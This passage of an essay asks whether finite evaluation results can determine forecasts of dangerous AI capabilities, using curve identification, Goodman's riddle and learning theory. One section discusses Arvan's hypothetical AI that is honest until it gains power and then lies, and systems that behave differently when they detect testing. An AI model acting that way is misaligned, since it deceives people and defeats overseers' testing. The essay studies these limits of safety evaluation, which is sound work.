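# Can finite evaluation data determine forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities?

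## Capability forecasts and what it means for data to determine them

AI companies test their systems for capabilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests only work on existing systems, but many safety decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or how soon to have stronger security in place, concern systems that haven't been built yet. To make those decisions, developers and outside evaluators use capability forecasts, which take the pattern in test results from one system to the next and extend it to future systems.

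In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that before training a new leading system, a developer should test weaker ones, both earlier releases and small experimental versions, and try to forecast what the planned run will produce. Sufficiently worrying results would be a reason to delay the run. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) were more doubtful in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Evaluators can interact directly with an existing system but must infer the capabilities of a future one, and they judged that evaluations could not yet support that inference reliably. Part of the disagreement is about whether the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer, a question statisticians ask of any inference.

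### How a safety forecast is made

A safety threshold is a level of capability above which a developer treats a system as dangerous or in need of stronger safeguards. A safety forecast is a prediction of whether or when untested systems will cross that threshold.

A forecaster begins by testing some systems, and the finite set of results is the record. The tested range is the span of inputs the record covers, where the input might be release date, the amount of training computation, or the number of attempts a system gets at a task. Results depend on the tester's skill as well as on the system. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory bugs of one type in a benchmark, then 71% on a single attempt after another team gave it better supporting software. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly treats a one-time test result as a lower bound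 on what a system can do.

The forecaster next chooses a curve family. A capability curve is a function that links capability to the input, and a curve family is the set of curves the forecaster allows as candidates, such as all straight lines or all S-shaped curves. The forecaster also has to decide which systems belong on the same curve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, reports that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" systems (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. For systems without that feature, the figure is 6 points a year. If both lines are extended for two years from the same starting score, they end 16 points apart.

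The forecaster then picks the member of the family that fits the record best, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, extends this curve to the input of interest, and compares its value there with the threshold. For example, under a template safety policy published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, the developer uses scaling laws, which are curves relating performance to scale, to work out how much training computation would take its systems past the policy's thresholds.

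The final comparison with a threshold requires judgement, because developers usually define thresholds in words. OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offence includes a system that can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. No test score is equivalent to that ability, so OpenAI sets score levels in advance as proxies and weighs them alongside expert judgement.

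Anthropic, the developer of the Claude systems, recently based a formal safety decision on a forecast. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, includes a threshold for automated AI research. The company considers it met if its systems could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research dramatically accelerates AI progress, which it takes to mean a sustained doubling of the pace. One measure it tracks is its own version of Epoch's index, with a straight line fitted to its best systems' scores over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, placed the new system above the earlier trend line. The company attributed the gap to a one-time jump that had come with an earlier system, Claude Mythos Preview, and concluded that it had not met the threshold.

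Ten weeks later, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold after all. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and amended the registration statement for its share offering the next day, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the passage in which Anthropic explains this decision. The company relied on how capable it expected its future systems to be and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything it had observed in current systems. The policy permits this because it applies when the company either observes or expects the acceleration. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also stopped modelling the index scores as a one-time jump, because a change of slope now fitted them better. The quoted passage does not mention the fitted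 slope, so it is unclear how much the decision relied on the curve and how much on other evidence inside the company.

### A running example

This section uses an invented record of time horizons, with round numbers, to make the logic easier to follow. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Suppose a developer has released four generations of a system, at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, with time horizons of 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. In base-2 logarithms, where each doubling counts as one step, these are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The safety threshold is 12, or 4,096 minutes (about 68 hours). The developer wants to know whether the system at x = 6, three generations after the last one tested, will exceed the threshold.

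The straight line y = 2 + 2x goes through all four points exactly. At x = 6 it gives 14, or about 273 hours. The forecast is therefore that the developer's systems will cross the threshold, at x = 5.

Reading the line at x = 1.5, for a minor release between two tested generations, would be interpolation, a prediction inside the tested range. Reading it at x = 6 is extrapolation, a prediction outside that range. A similar distinction applies to the tasks in a test. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. One can expect it to score about 60% on further questions from the same set, but real-world tasks do not come from that set. Learning theory's standard guarantees, which depend on measures of a curve family's complexity such as its VC dimension, likewise cover only new cases from the same distribution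 as the old ones.

### What identification means

Although the fit in the example is perfect, whether the data determine the forecast depends on which other hypotheses the forecaster has allowed.

Call the curve family F. For each curve f in F, let P_f be the probability distribution of the results that testing would produce if f were the true curve. The forecast is some quantity computed from the curve, for instance f(6), its height at x = 6. The forecast is identified if no two curves in F produce the same data distribution and different forecasts. In symbols, for all f and g in F:

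if P_f = P_g, then f(6) = g(6).

The definition concerns the distribution the data are drawn from rather than the particular record in hand. Under this definition, what matters is what a forecaster could conclude from unlimited data of the same kind, with no sampling error. If two different forecasts would still be possible, collecting more of that data would not settle which is right.

In the running example, assume that each result is the height of the true curve plus a random error that averages zero and has the same distribution whichever curve is true. Unlimited testing of the four generations would then determine the curve's height only at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so two curves have the same data distribution exactly when they agree at those four inputs. If F contains only straight lines, two curves that agree there are the same line, and f(6) is identified. But if the true curve is not straight,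 a forecaster who assumes it is will get a very precise wrong answer from unlimited data.

When a forecast is not identified, the data can still narrow it. The identified range is the set of all forecasts compatible with the data distribution and the assumptions, and a forecast is identified when this range contains only one value. A wider range may still answer the safety question. If every value in the range is above the threshold of 12, the crossing is identified even though the exact value is not.

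A forecast can also be identified when the parameters of the curve are not. Suppose that progress comes from two sources, extra computation and better training methods, and that both grow by one unit per generation. The curve is y = a + bx + cx, where b is the contribution of computation and c that of methods. Because the two always grow together, no amount of data from these generations can separate them, and a split of 1.5 and 0.5 fits as well as 0.3 and 1.7. But every split that fits has b + c = 2, so all of them give 14 at x = 6. The forecaster needs to know only the sum, provided that both sources keep growing as before. If a chip shortage stops computation from growing after x = 3 while methods keep improving at the same rate, the forecast for x = 6 becomes 8 + 3c, which the same data cannot determine.

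### Noise, near-equal fits and non-identification

A forecast that deserves little confidence may suffer from any of three troubles, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest is too little data, or data with too much noise. Keep the family of straight lines, but suppose that each logarithm carries an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, equivalent to a factor of two in minutes. The least-squares forecast at x = 6 is a weighted sum of the four results, with weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. An error in the latest result therefore enters the forecast 1.6 times over. The 95% interval at x = 6 runs from about 10 to 18, with the threshold well inside it, whereas in the middle of the tested range the interval is only about one step either way. Here more testing helps. With a hundred independent measurements per generation, the interval at x = 6 shrinks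 to 14 ± 0.4. (Independent is a demanding word. A hundred runs of one flawed benchmark share its flaws.)

thezvi raises this kind of doubt about Mythos 5.2 itself, which Anthropic judged to be short of the threshold on observed performance. The estimate of accelerated progress was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 refits came out at 2 or more. If the threshold is a doubling, such an estimate cannot rule out that the company has already reached it.

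Near-equal fits are curves that have almost the same errors on the record but may give different forecasts. Suppose the family includes gently curved lines, such as y = 1.85 + 2.45x − 0.15x². At the four tested inputs its heights are 1.85, 4.15, 6.15 and 7.85, so it misses each result by 0.15, or about 11% in minutes. Few evaluators would trust a time horizon to within 11%. Yet at x = 6 this curve reaches only 11.15, about 38 hours, which is below the threshold. The forecast is still identified in this family, because heights at four inputs are more than enough to fix a quadratic curve, so sufficient data would distinguish the two curves. But with errors of the size assumed above, the difference between them would reach two standard errors only after about 45 independent measurements in every generation, so one measurement per generation is too few to settle the forecast in practice.

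True non-identification is a different kind of problem. Suppose the family contains lines that may bend once, at x = 3, and then continue with any slope from 0 to 2. All the curves that fit the record are identical up to x = 3. After that, a slope of 2 gives the original forecast of 14, a slope of 1 gives 11, and a slope of 0 gives 8. The identified range is therefore 8 to 14, which includes the threshold. Retesting the four systems a million times would not rule out any value in that range, and neither would testing a thousand minor releases between x = 0 and x = 3.

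A further assumption or a new kind of data, a result from beyond the bend, would narrow the range. If the forecaster has good grounds for thinking that the later slope will be at least 1.5, the range becomes 12.5 to 14 and the crossing is identified. A score at x = 4 would determine the forecast if the line could bend only at x = 3. If it could also bend later, a score of 10 at x = 4 would still leave a range of 10 to 14 at x = 6.

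Error bars do not usually include this last source of uncertainty. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, fit a curve to synthetic training runs and extend it to illustrate how uncertainty grows with distance. Their 90% band widens steadily beyond the runs, but it is conditional on the chosen form of curve. The same kind of band around the straight line in the running example would account for noise if the trend is straight, but not for the possibility that it bends.

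### Held-out testing

The usual way to check a fitted curve is to fit it to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Zhao and Ren recommend doing this for scaling laws, with some scales held out and training runs repeated from different random starting points. They also advise looking for a trend in the errors, which can reveal a changing slope before anyone commits a larger budget.

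The results a forecaster holds out determine how far the test extrapolates. If x = 1 is removed from the running example, the line through the other points correctly predicts 4, but this only tests interpolation. If x = 3 is removed, the line through the first three points correctly predicts 8, which tests extrapolation by one generation. Removing both x = 2 and x = 3 tests extrapolation by two generations. The actual forecast reaches three generations ahead, and the record is too short to test that, because holding out three results would leave a single point, through which any number of lines can pass.

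Held-out tests catch some bad curve families. If the true curve were the gently bending one above, a straight line fitted to its first three heights would predict 8.35 for the fourth, where the true value is 7.85, and a forecaster with precise enough measurements would notice the error. Held-out tests can't distinguish the straight line from the line that bends at x = 3, because the two agree at every input in the record. Whichever of those results the forecaster holds out, both curves predict them equally well.

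Comparing a forecast with the next system's result is also a held-out test, and a stricter one, because nobody can tune the curve to a result that does not exist yet. In September, Anthropic interpreted its index in a way that in effect forecast that scores would keep rising at the old rate from a higher level. By November, a steeper slope fitted better. That forecast extrapolated over only a single release, and the next release will test the new slope in the same way.

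## Why an unrestricted curve family supports contradictory forecasts

The bent lines in the running example could only give forecasts between 8 and 14, because the family limited their slopes. A forecaster who allows every possible curve gives up those limits. Then, for any forecast whatever, some curve fits the four results perfectly and gives that forecast. This is the basis of a general argument against forecasting from finite data:

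1. The record is finite, so some inputs remain untested.
2. For any untested input and any value, the family contains a curve that fits the record perfectly and takes that value at that input.
3. The only ground for choosing one curve over another is how well it fits the record.
4. Therefore the record gives no reason to prefer any forecast for the untested input to any other.

The argument is valid, and nobody disputes that evaluation records are finite. The claim about the curve family follows from algebra. Most of the dispute is about whether fit to the data is the only basis for choosing between curves.

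### Building a curve for any forecast

Consider the expression x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). It equals zero at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, because one of its four factors is zero at each of those inputs. At x = 6 it equals 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360. Adding some multiple c of it to the straight line gives

y = 2 + 2x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

This curve passes through all four results for any value of c, and its height at x = 6 is 14 + 360c. With c = −1/90, the forecast is 10, or about 17 hours, below the threshold of 12. With c = 1/60, it is 20, or about 17,500 hours, far above the threshold. Setting c = (v − 14)/360 produces any other forecast v.

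Values of c this small barely change the curve inside the tested range. Between x = 0 and x = 3, the absolute value of the added expression never exceeds 1, so the curve with c = −1/90 stays within about 0.01 of the line. This changes the time horizon in minutes by less than 1%. Testing a minor release at x = 1.5 would reveal the difference only if evaluators could measure time horizons to better than half a percent.

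The same method works for any record. Suppose there are n results, y₁ to yₙ, at different inputs x₁ to xₙ, and let g be any curve that fits them. (One always exists, since a polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through any n such points.) To reach the value v at an untested input x*, take

f(x) = g(x) + [v − g(x*)] · [(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)] / [(x* − x₁)(x* − x₂)…(x* − xₙ)].

At every tested input, one factor in the numerator is zero, so f equals g there. At x*, the fraction equals 1, so f equals v. The denominator is never zero because x* differs from every tested input.

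New results can rule out particular curves, but other curves that fit all the data and give different forecasts will remain. If the system at x = 4 scores 10, as the straight line predicts, that rules out both of the curves above, which predict 9.7 and 10.4. But x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) equals 720 at x = 6, so adding −1/180 or 1/120 of it to the line gives curves that fit the new score and again forecast 10 and 20. The same problem arises with noisy data, because the added term is zero at every tested input, so f and g have identical errors on the record, however large those errors are. In an unrestricted family, the forecast is therefore not identified, and its identified range includes every number.

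Even results at every input between 0 and 3 would not determine the forecast, because an unrestricted family includes curves that follow the line exactly up to x = 3 and take any values after that. Such results would rule out the polynomial construction, since two polynomials that agree at infinitely many inputs are the same polynomial.

### Contrived curves and falling capability

AI evaluators would probably find some of these curves implausible. The curve with c = −1/90 peaks at about 10.7 between x = 5 and x = 6, then falls to 6.7 by x = 7, below the value for the last system tested. Developers do not usually build successors that are worse than their existing systems, so it seems fair to allow only curves that never fall.

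Requiring that the curve never fall limits its height from above and below within the tested range. At x = 1.5, for example, the curve must lie between 4 and 6. Beyond that range, the requirement rules out every forecast below 8, the last result, but sets no upper limit. Each of the following curves passes through all four results, and only the one with c = −1/90 ever falls.

| Curve | Height at x = 4 | Height at x = 5 | Height at x = 6 |
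|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Line plus added term, c = −1/90 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Line plus added term, c = 1/60 | 10.4 | 14 | 20 |
| Plateau from x = 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plateau, then a sudden jump after x = 5 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

Excluding the falling curve narrows the identified range to 8 and above. That range still includes forecasts on both sides of the threshold, so the safety question remains open. Requiring smooth curves would not settle it, because a smooth curve can rise steeply enough to replace the jump. Limiting how fast capability can grow would put an upper bound on the forecast, but that limit is a further assumption.

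Some rival curves are also serious proposals about how AI is progressing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative to the exponential reading of the time-horizon data and compares the two only on results already used for fitting.

A straight line may well be much more plausible than a plateau followed by a jump, but the fit does not establish this. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two curves after testing equal the odds before testing, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of the results under each curve. When the curves agree at every tested input, the results are equally probable under both, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. Someone who thought the line 50 times as probable as the jump before testing should still think so afterwards. A forecaster may have excellent reasons for those odds, such as knowledge of how developers build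 successive systems, or a general preference for simple curves. But a forecaster who relies on these reasons has dropped the premise that fit is the only ground for choosing a curve.

### Goodman's riddle

The same problem arises in predictions that don't involve numbers or curves. In *A Query on Confirmation*, Goodman (1946) imagined drawing a marble from a bowl on each of 99 days, the last of them VE day, and getting a red one every time. We would expect the next marble to be red. We can call a marble S if it is red and drawn by VE day, or not red and drawn later. All 99 marbles are then both red and S. If their all being red supports the prediction that the next one will be red, their all being S seems to support the prediction that the next one will be S, and therefore not red. We can also define S without a date, as "red and not marble number 100, or not red and marble number 100".

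Goodman's later and better-known version concerns emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain future time and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but emeralds first seen after that time will be green if the first description continues to hold and blue if the second does. Goodman had shown only by examples that, without some test of which generalisations are law-like, any data can "confirm" any prediction. Becker (1977) gave a general argument for this in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, proposes a solution but reports that none has won wide acceptance after 70 years.

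What looks like a switch in a definition depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so the apparent switch in "grue" is not enough reason to dismiss it. Goodman gave another example, a machine that tosses out one ball a minute, with every third ball red. After 96 tosses, one might predict that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. A theory of confirmation current at the time put the support for this prediction at 4/27 if one described each toss separately, and at 1 if one described the tosses in groups of three.

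The running example has the same feature. We can define a new input z = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)/120, which equals x at the four tested generations. Plotted against z, the curve with c = 1/60 is the straight line y = 2 + 2z, and the original line bends. At the sixth generation z is 9, so extending the straight line gives 20 on this axis and 14 on the usual one.

Norton, in *How the formal equivalence of grue and green defeats what is new*, replies that the riddle requires a perfect symmetry between the ordinary description and the odd one, which exists only in contrived settings, such as a rewriting of all of science in grue-like terms. This seems a good answer to z, because release numbers, dates and budgets give x a meaning outside the graph, while nothing about the sixth generation corresponds to the number 9. But it doesn't help us choose between two meaningful inputs that have so far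 risen in step, such as generation number and the logarithm of training computation. If the logarithm then starts to rise faster, straight lines drawn against the two inputs give different forecasts for x = 6.

### Projectibility in AI evaluation

Goodman called a predicate projectible if we can properly extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the idea to AI testing with the example of an AI system that scores well on a set of legal questions. An evaluator could describe the success as general legal reasoning, as answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied, or as recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Each description fits all the scored answers, but they lead to different forecasts when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and citing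 them. More questions written under the same narrow rule as the original set may not distinguish between the descriptions.

Evaluators actually use these descriptions, so we cannot dismiss them as we might dismiss "grue". Reynolds responds by judging each extension separately, from particular results to particular new cases under stated conditions. Support for an extension commonly comes from sampling the target cases directly, deliberately varying whatever might change the result, background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeating the study on something new, such as another line of systems or a later period.

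A capability forecast can't rely on direct sampling, because nobody can test a system that does not exist yet. Other kinds of evidence are partly available. A developer can run small experiments that vary computation while holding methods fixed, draw on what it knows about chip supply, or check whether another company's systems have already passed the same level without slowing down. Each would give a reason to prefer some curves, independent of their fit to the four results. Reynolds wants evaluators to state the rule they use to extend a result, so that others can inspect and revise it, but doesn't claim to have solved the problem of induction.

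### Arvan's argument about safety testing

The philosopher Marcus Arvan applies the same reasoning to systems that developers have already built and tested. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), a Scientific American opinion article that restates a proof from the journal AI & Society, compares two functions that a system might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to do so until the system gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Both imply the same behaviour before that moment, so no earlier test could show which one the system had learned. The date has since passed without any AI system gaining such power, but a later date would work equally well, as an extra factor did for the polynomials. Arvan concludes that safety testing can at best create the illusion that developers have solved the problem.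 The conclusion extends to interpretability, the study of a system's internal workings, because researchers can observe those workings only under a limited set of conditions too.

A puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein underlies this problem, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) also applies it to language models. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Your past sums would be the same whether you meant "plus" or "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Those sums therefore don't determine whether 68 and 57 should make 125 or 5.

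Part of Arvan's case has good support. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a narrower result about systems whose behaviour can depend on signs that someone is testing them. If some of the hypotheses under consideration imply the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour elsewhere, passing a finite set of tests shows only that a system belongs to the class of systems that would pass. The theorem rests on explicit assumptions about what the system can do and what evaluators can observe, and Santos-Grueiro denies that it makes testing uninformative.

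There is evidence of the same difficulty in text prediction. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues point out in *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models* that two systems can predict test data equally well and still behave very differently. Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that several explanations of a system's workings can fit the same observations and diverge arbitrarily on new data.

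Arvan's conclusion is much stronger than any of this, and one weakness in his argument is its standard of proof. A question on the LessWrong forum, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, makes essentially the same argument. In reply, Seth Herd grants that permanent alignment is impossible in the limit, but he thinks the same is probably true of anything permanent, and that the failure might be billions of years away. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a demanding standard, under which a single violation on any possible input makes a system misaligned. Finite testing alone cannot show that a system meets that standard across unlimited inputs, but a developer deciding whether to offer a system to the public for a year needs a weaker claim.

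Another LessWrong commenter objects that evidence can come from sources other than testing. The division circuit in a computer chip accepts more pairs of numbers than anyone could test in a lifetime. After a flaw in one such circuit led to an expensive recall in 1994, Intel turned to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design. According to the commenter, Intel has since avoided another major recall over a design mistake. The commenter admits that a superhuman AI system is a far harder case, and the comparison is also limited because nobody can yet specify honesty as precisely as engineers can specify what a divider should do. Still, the example shows that assurance is possible without testing every input, because knowledge of a mechanism can exclude infinitely many alternatives at once.

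Mechanism also matters in Arvan's example, because a system can change its behaviour on a certain date only if something in its inputs reveals the date. Testers can vary those inputs, which would expose a crude date trigger but not a trigger they cannot imitate convincingly. Real control over critical infrastructure, Arvan's own example of an untested condition, may be such a trigger.

The LessWrong question considers the objection that its argument applies equally to gravity, which has worked every year so far but could in principle stop next year. It answers that simple explanations are reliable in nature but not for AI systems, because learning algorithms can have complex and unintended effects. This worry is reasonable, but it is a claim about how training works, so it needs evidence about trained systems. The infinite number of possible functions doesn't support it, because that number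 is infinite for gravity too. Evidence about training could either strengthen or weaken the case for suspicion.

As a remedy, Arvan recommends in Scientific American that we keep AI systems in line as societies do with people, through policing, military force and social incentives. But trusting a deterrent means assuming that it will work in future cases because it worked in a finite number of past ones. If the proof rules out relying on safety testing, it also rules out relying on deterrents.

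### Partial answers from behaviour

Given some assumptions about how a system makes decisions, observers can use its past behaviour to narrow down what it will do in a new setting, but not to determine it completely. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a system chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that its expectations are accurate in the environment where it was observed. They then ask which choices observers can rule out in a new environment.

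In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. Observers know how each treatment turns out for ordinary patients. They want to know which treatment the system would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a set level. Two different internal models of the world match everything the observers have seen but favour opposite treatments. Under the bounds Bellot and colleagues derive, the expected advantage of one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data, the range would be −1 to 1. The observations narrow it, but it still includes zero, so neither treatment is ruled out.

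In other cases the data do rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for this, which observers can check using recorded behaviour. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Ruling out a dangerous choice is a useful safety guarantee, even though infinitely many internal pictures remain possible.

### Why possible curves need not be equally credible

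In the academic version of the argument, Arvan also argues that for every aligned function that fits the evidence there are infinitely many misaligned ones, and infers that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment. But there are also infinitely many aligned functions, since a truthful system could change its wording after any given date without lying. Comparing two infinite collections does not produce odds. More importantly, an infinite collection of possibilities can have a small total probability.

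New data can change a forecast even when infinitely many rival curves still fit the results. In the running example, suppose that after the four results a forecaster gives the straight line a probability of 90%. The other 10% is spread over infinitely many curves that follow the line up to some generation and then stay flat: 5% for a plateau from x = 3, 2.5% for one from x = 4, 1.25% for one from x = 5, and so on, halving each time. The system at x = 6 stays below the threshold only if the plateau starts at x = 3 or x = 4, so the forecaster gives a 92.5% probability that it reaches the threshold. If the system at x = 4 then scores 10, that rules out the plateau from x = 3, and the probability rises to 97.4%.

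The forecaster could not treat all the plateaus as equally probable, because there are infinitely many of them. If each had the same positive probability, however small, the total would exceed 100%, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero.

A second forecaster could reach 62.5% instead of 92.5% by giving the straight line 50% and spreading the other half over the plateaus in the same halving pattern. Both forecasters have seen the same four results, and every curve they consider fits those results perfectly, so the results give no reason to prefer either forecast. To settle their disagreement before the next release, they would have to argue about something else, such as whether computation and research ideas will keep growing as they have so far.

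## Learnability: what a limit on complexity guarantees

The argument for contradictory forecasts depends on a family of rules so rich that it can fit any record. In statistical learning theory, the mathematics of prediction from examples, researchers limit the family before anyone sees the data and work out what that limit guarantees. They have found the exact condition a family must meet to be learnable, and how many examples learning requires. Their goal is more modest, because the chosen rule only has to be right about most new cases, and those cases have to come from the same source as the old ones.

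Much of the theory concerns yes-or-no rules, such as a rule for whether an AI system has a certain capability.

### Probably approximately correct

Suppose an evaluator has a large catalogue of existing AI systems and wants to predict whether each one can complete a certain hacking task, based on how much computation was used to train it. Testing is expensive, so the evaluator tests a random sample and fits a rule to the results.

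An unknown true rule gives the correct answer for every system. A sampling distribution D, which the evaluator doesn't need to know, gives the probability of drawing each system from the catalogue. The error of a candidate rule is the probability that it gives the wrong answer for a new system drawn from D. The evaluator picks the largest acceptable error, ε, and the largest acceptable probability, δ, of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the chosen rule's error exceeds ε. Leslie Valiant introduced this framework in 1984. It is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning because the chosen rule must be approximately correct, to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

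A family of rules is PAC learnable if there is a method for choosing a rule from test results, and a sample size m that depends only on ε, δ and the family, such that for every distribution D and every true rule in the family:

with probability at least 1 − δ over m independent draws from D, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε.

This definition is demanding because the evaluator must be able to name the number of tests before knowing anything about the catalogue. It also assumes that the family contains a perfect rule. Without that assumption, the goal becomes an error within ε of the error of the best rule in the family. If that rule is wrong 20% of the time, the guarantee is an error of at most 20% plus ε.

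### One threshold and 59 tests

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) analyses a family of rules that each have a single cut-off. In its example, patients have a disease if the level of some protein in their blood is at or below an unknown threshold. For our evaluator, the equivalent rule is that the capability is absent below some training scale t and present from t upwards.

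The evaluator tests m random systems and sets the estimated cut-off at the smallest scale where the capability appeared. If it never appeared, the rule predicts "absent" at every scale. The estimate can be too high but never too low, so the rule is wrong only for systems between the true cut-off t and the estimate, which have the capability although the rule predicts they don't.

Now mark off a band of scales that starts at t and extends upwards until a random draw has probability ε of landing in it. If at least one tested system falls in the band, so does the estimate, and all the remaining mistakes lie inside the band. The error is then at most ε. It can exceed ε only if all m systems miss the band. Each misses with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so the evaluator needs

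(1 − ε)^m ≤ δ, which means m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For a 5% error at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 tests are enough. (If fewer than 5% of systems have the capability, there is no such band, but then the rule can't be wrong more than 5% of the time.) Reducing the error to 1% at the same confidence takes 299 tests, while raising the confidence to 99% at the original error takes 90. None of these numbers depends on where the threshold is or what the catalogue contains.

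This rule errs only by missing systems that have the capability. An evaluator who prefers false alarms can put the cut-off just above the largest scale at which the capability was absent. The same calculation gives 59 tests, and the rule then errs only by flagging harmless systems. The definition of error counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the evaluator has to choose between them on other grounds.

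While checking their proof by computer, Tassarotti and colleagues found that three standard textbooks either get the corresponding argument wrong or skip its hardest step. The difficulty is that a band with probability exactly ε may not exist. For example, if half the catalogue consists of variants of one base system, all with the same training scale, there may be no band with a probability of exactly 5%. The shortest band with a probability of at least 5% works instead, because any mistakes then lie strictly below its upper end, where the total probability is at most 5%.

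### Shattering and VC dimension

The threshold family is easy to learn because it can fit few patterns of results. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis devised a measure of a family's capacity to fit patterns. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n inputs "present" or "absent". A family shatters a set of n inputs if every labelling matches some rule in the family. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

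A threshold rule can label a single input either way. With two inputs, one labelling is out of reach:

| Smaller scale | Larger scale | Threshold rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | cut-off above both |
| absent | present | cut-off between them |
| present | present | cut-off at or below both |
| present | absent | none |

The VC dimension is therefore 1. If the evaluator also allows capabilities that appear at one scale and vanish at a larger one, each rule marks out an interval. This family shatters two inputs, but no interval can produce "present, absent, present" on three inputs, so its VC dimension is 2.

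An evaluator might also plot systems by two measurements, such as training computation and amount of fine-tuning, and separate the capable from the incapable with a straight line. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three points in a triangle, but they can't produce every labelling of any set of four. For example, if two opposite corners of a square are labelled capable and the other two incapable, every line gets at least one corner wrong. With k measurements, such linear rules have VC dimension k + 1, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) show in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*.

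This framework applies to capability curves if we ask whether a result lies above the curve. The rules "above the line y = a + bx" have VC dimension 2, and the corresponding rules for polynomials of degree k have VC dimension k + 1. If we allow polynomials of every degree, the VC dimension is infinite, because every finite record has a polynomial that fits it.

### The learnability theorem

The central result of the theory is that a family of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, the number of tests needed is of the order of

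(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε if the family contains a perfect rule, and

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² if it may not.

"Of the order of" omits a constant factor that is the same for every family. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar credit Steve Hanneke with completing the formula for perfect rules in 2016. Halving the acceptable error doubles the number of tests needed when there is a perfect rule and quadruples it otherwise. A perfect rule makes no mistakes, so the evaluator can discard a candidate after one mistake. Without a perfect rule, the evaluator has to compare error rates, whose uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of tests.

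A family of only N rules, one of them perfect, shows why the theorem holds. A rule with an error above ε passes m random tests without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that at least one such rule passes every test is therefore at most N·e^(−εm), which falls to δ once m reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. At 5% error and 95% confidence, a family of 1,000 rules needs 199 tests and a family of a million needs 337. If no rule has to be perfect, the corresponding bound in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives 2,120 tests for 1,000 rules, enough to bring the measured error of every rule within five percentage points of its true error at the same confidence.

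Most families, including the threshold family, contain infinitely many rules, so the proof has to replace N with something finite. It uses an imaginary second sample of m cases, drawn in the same way as the first. A rule that fits the first sample but has a large true error will probably make many mistakes on the second, so it is enough to show that it is unlikely that any rule does well on the first and badly on the second. This comparison involves only 2m inputs, so rules that agree on all of them can be treated as one. Because both samples come from the same distribution, swapping cases between them at random doesn't change the probabilities. If a rule makes many mistakes, they are therefore very unlikely to all land in the second sample.

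What remains is to count the different labellings that the family can produce on those inputs. By a result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a family with VC dimension d can produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

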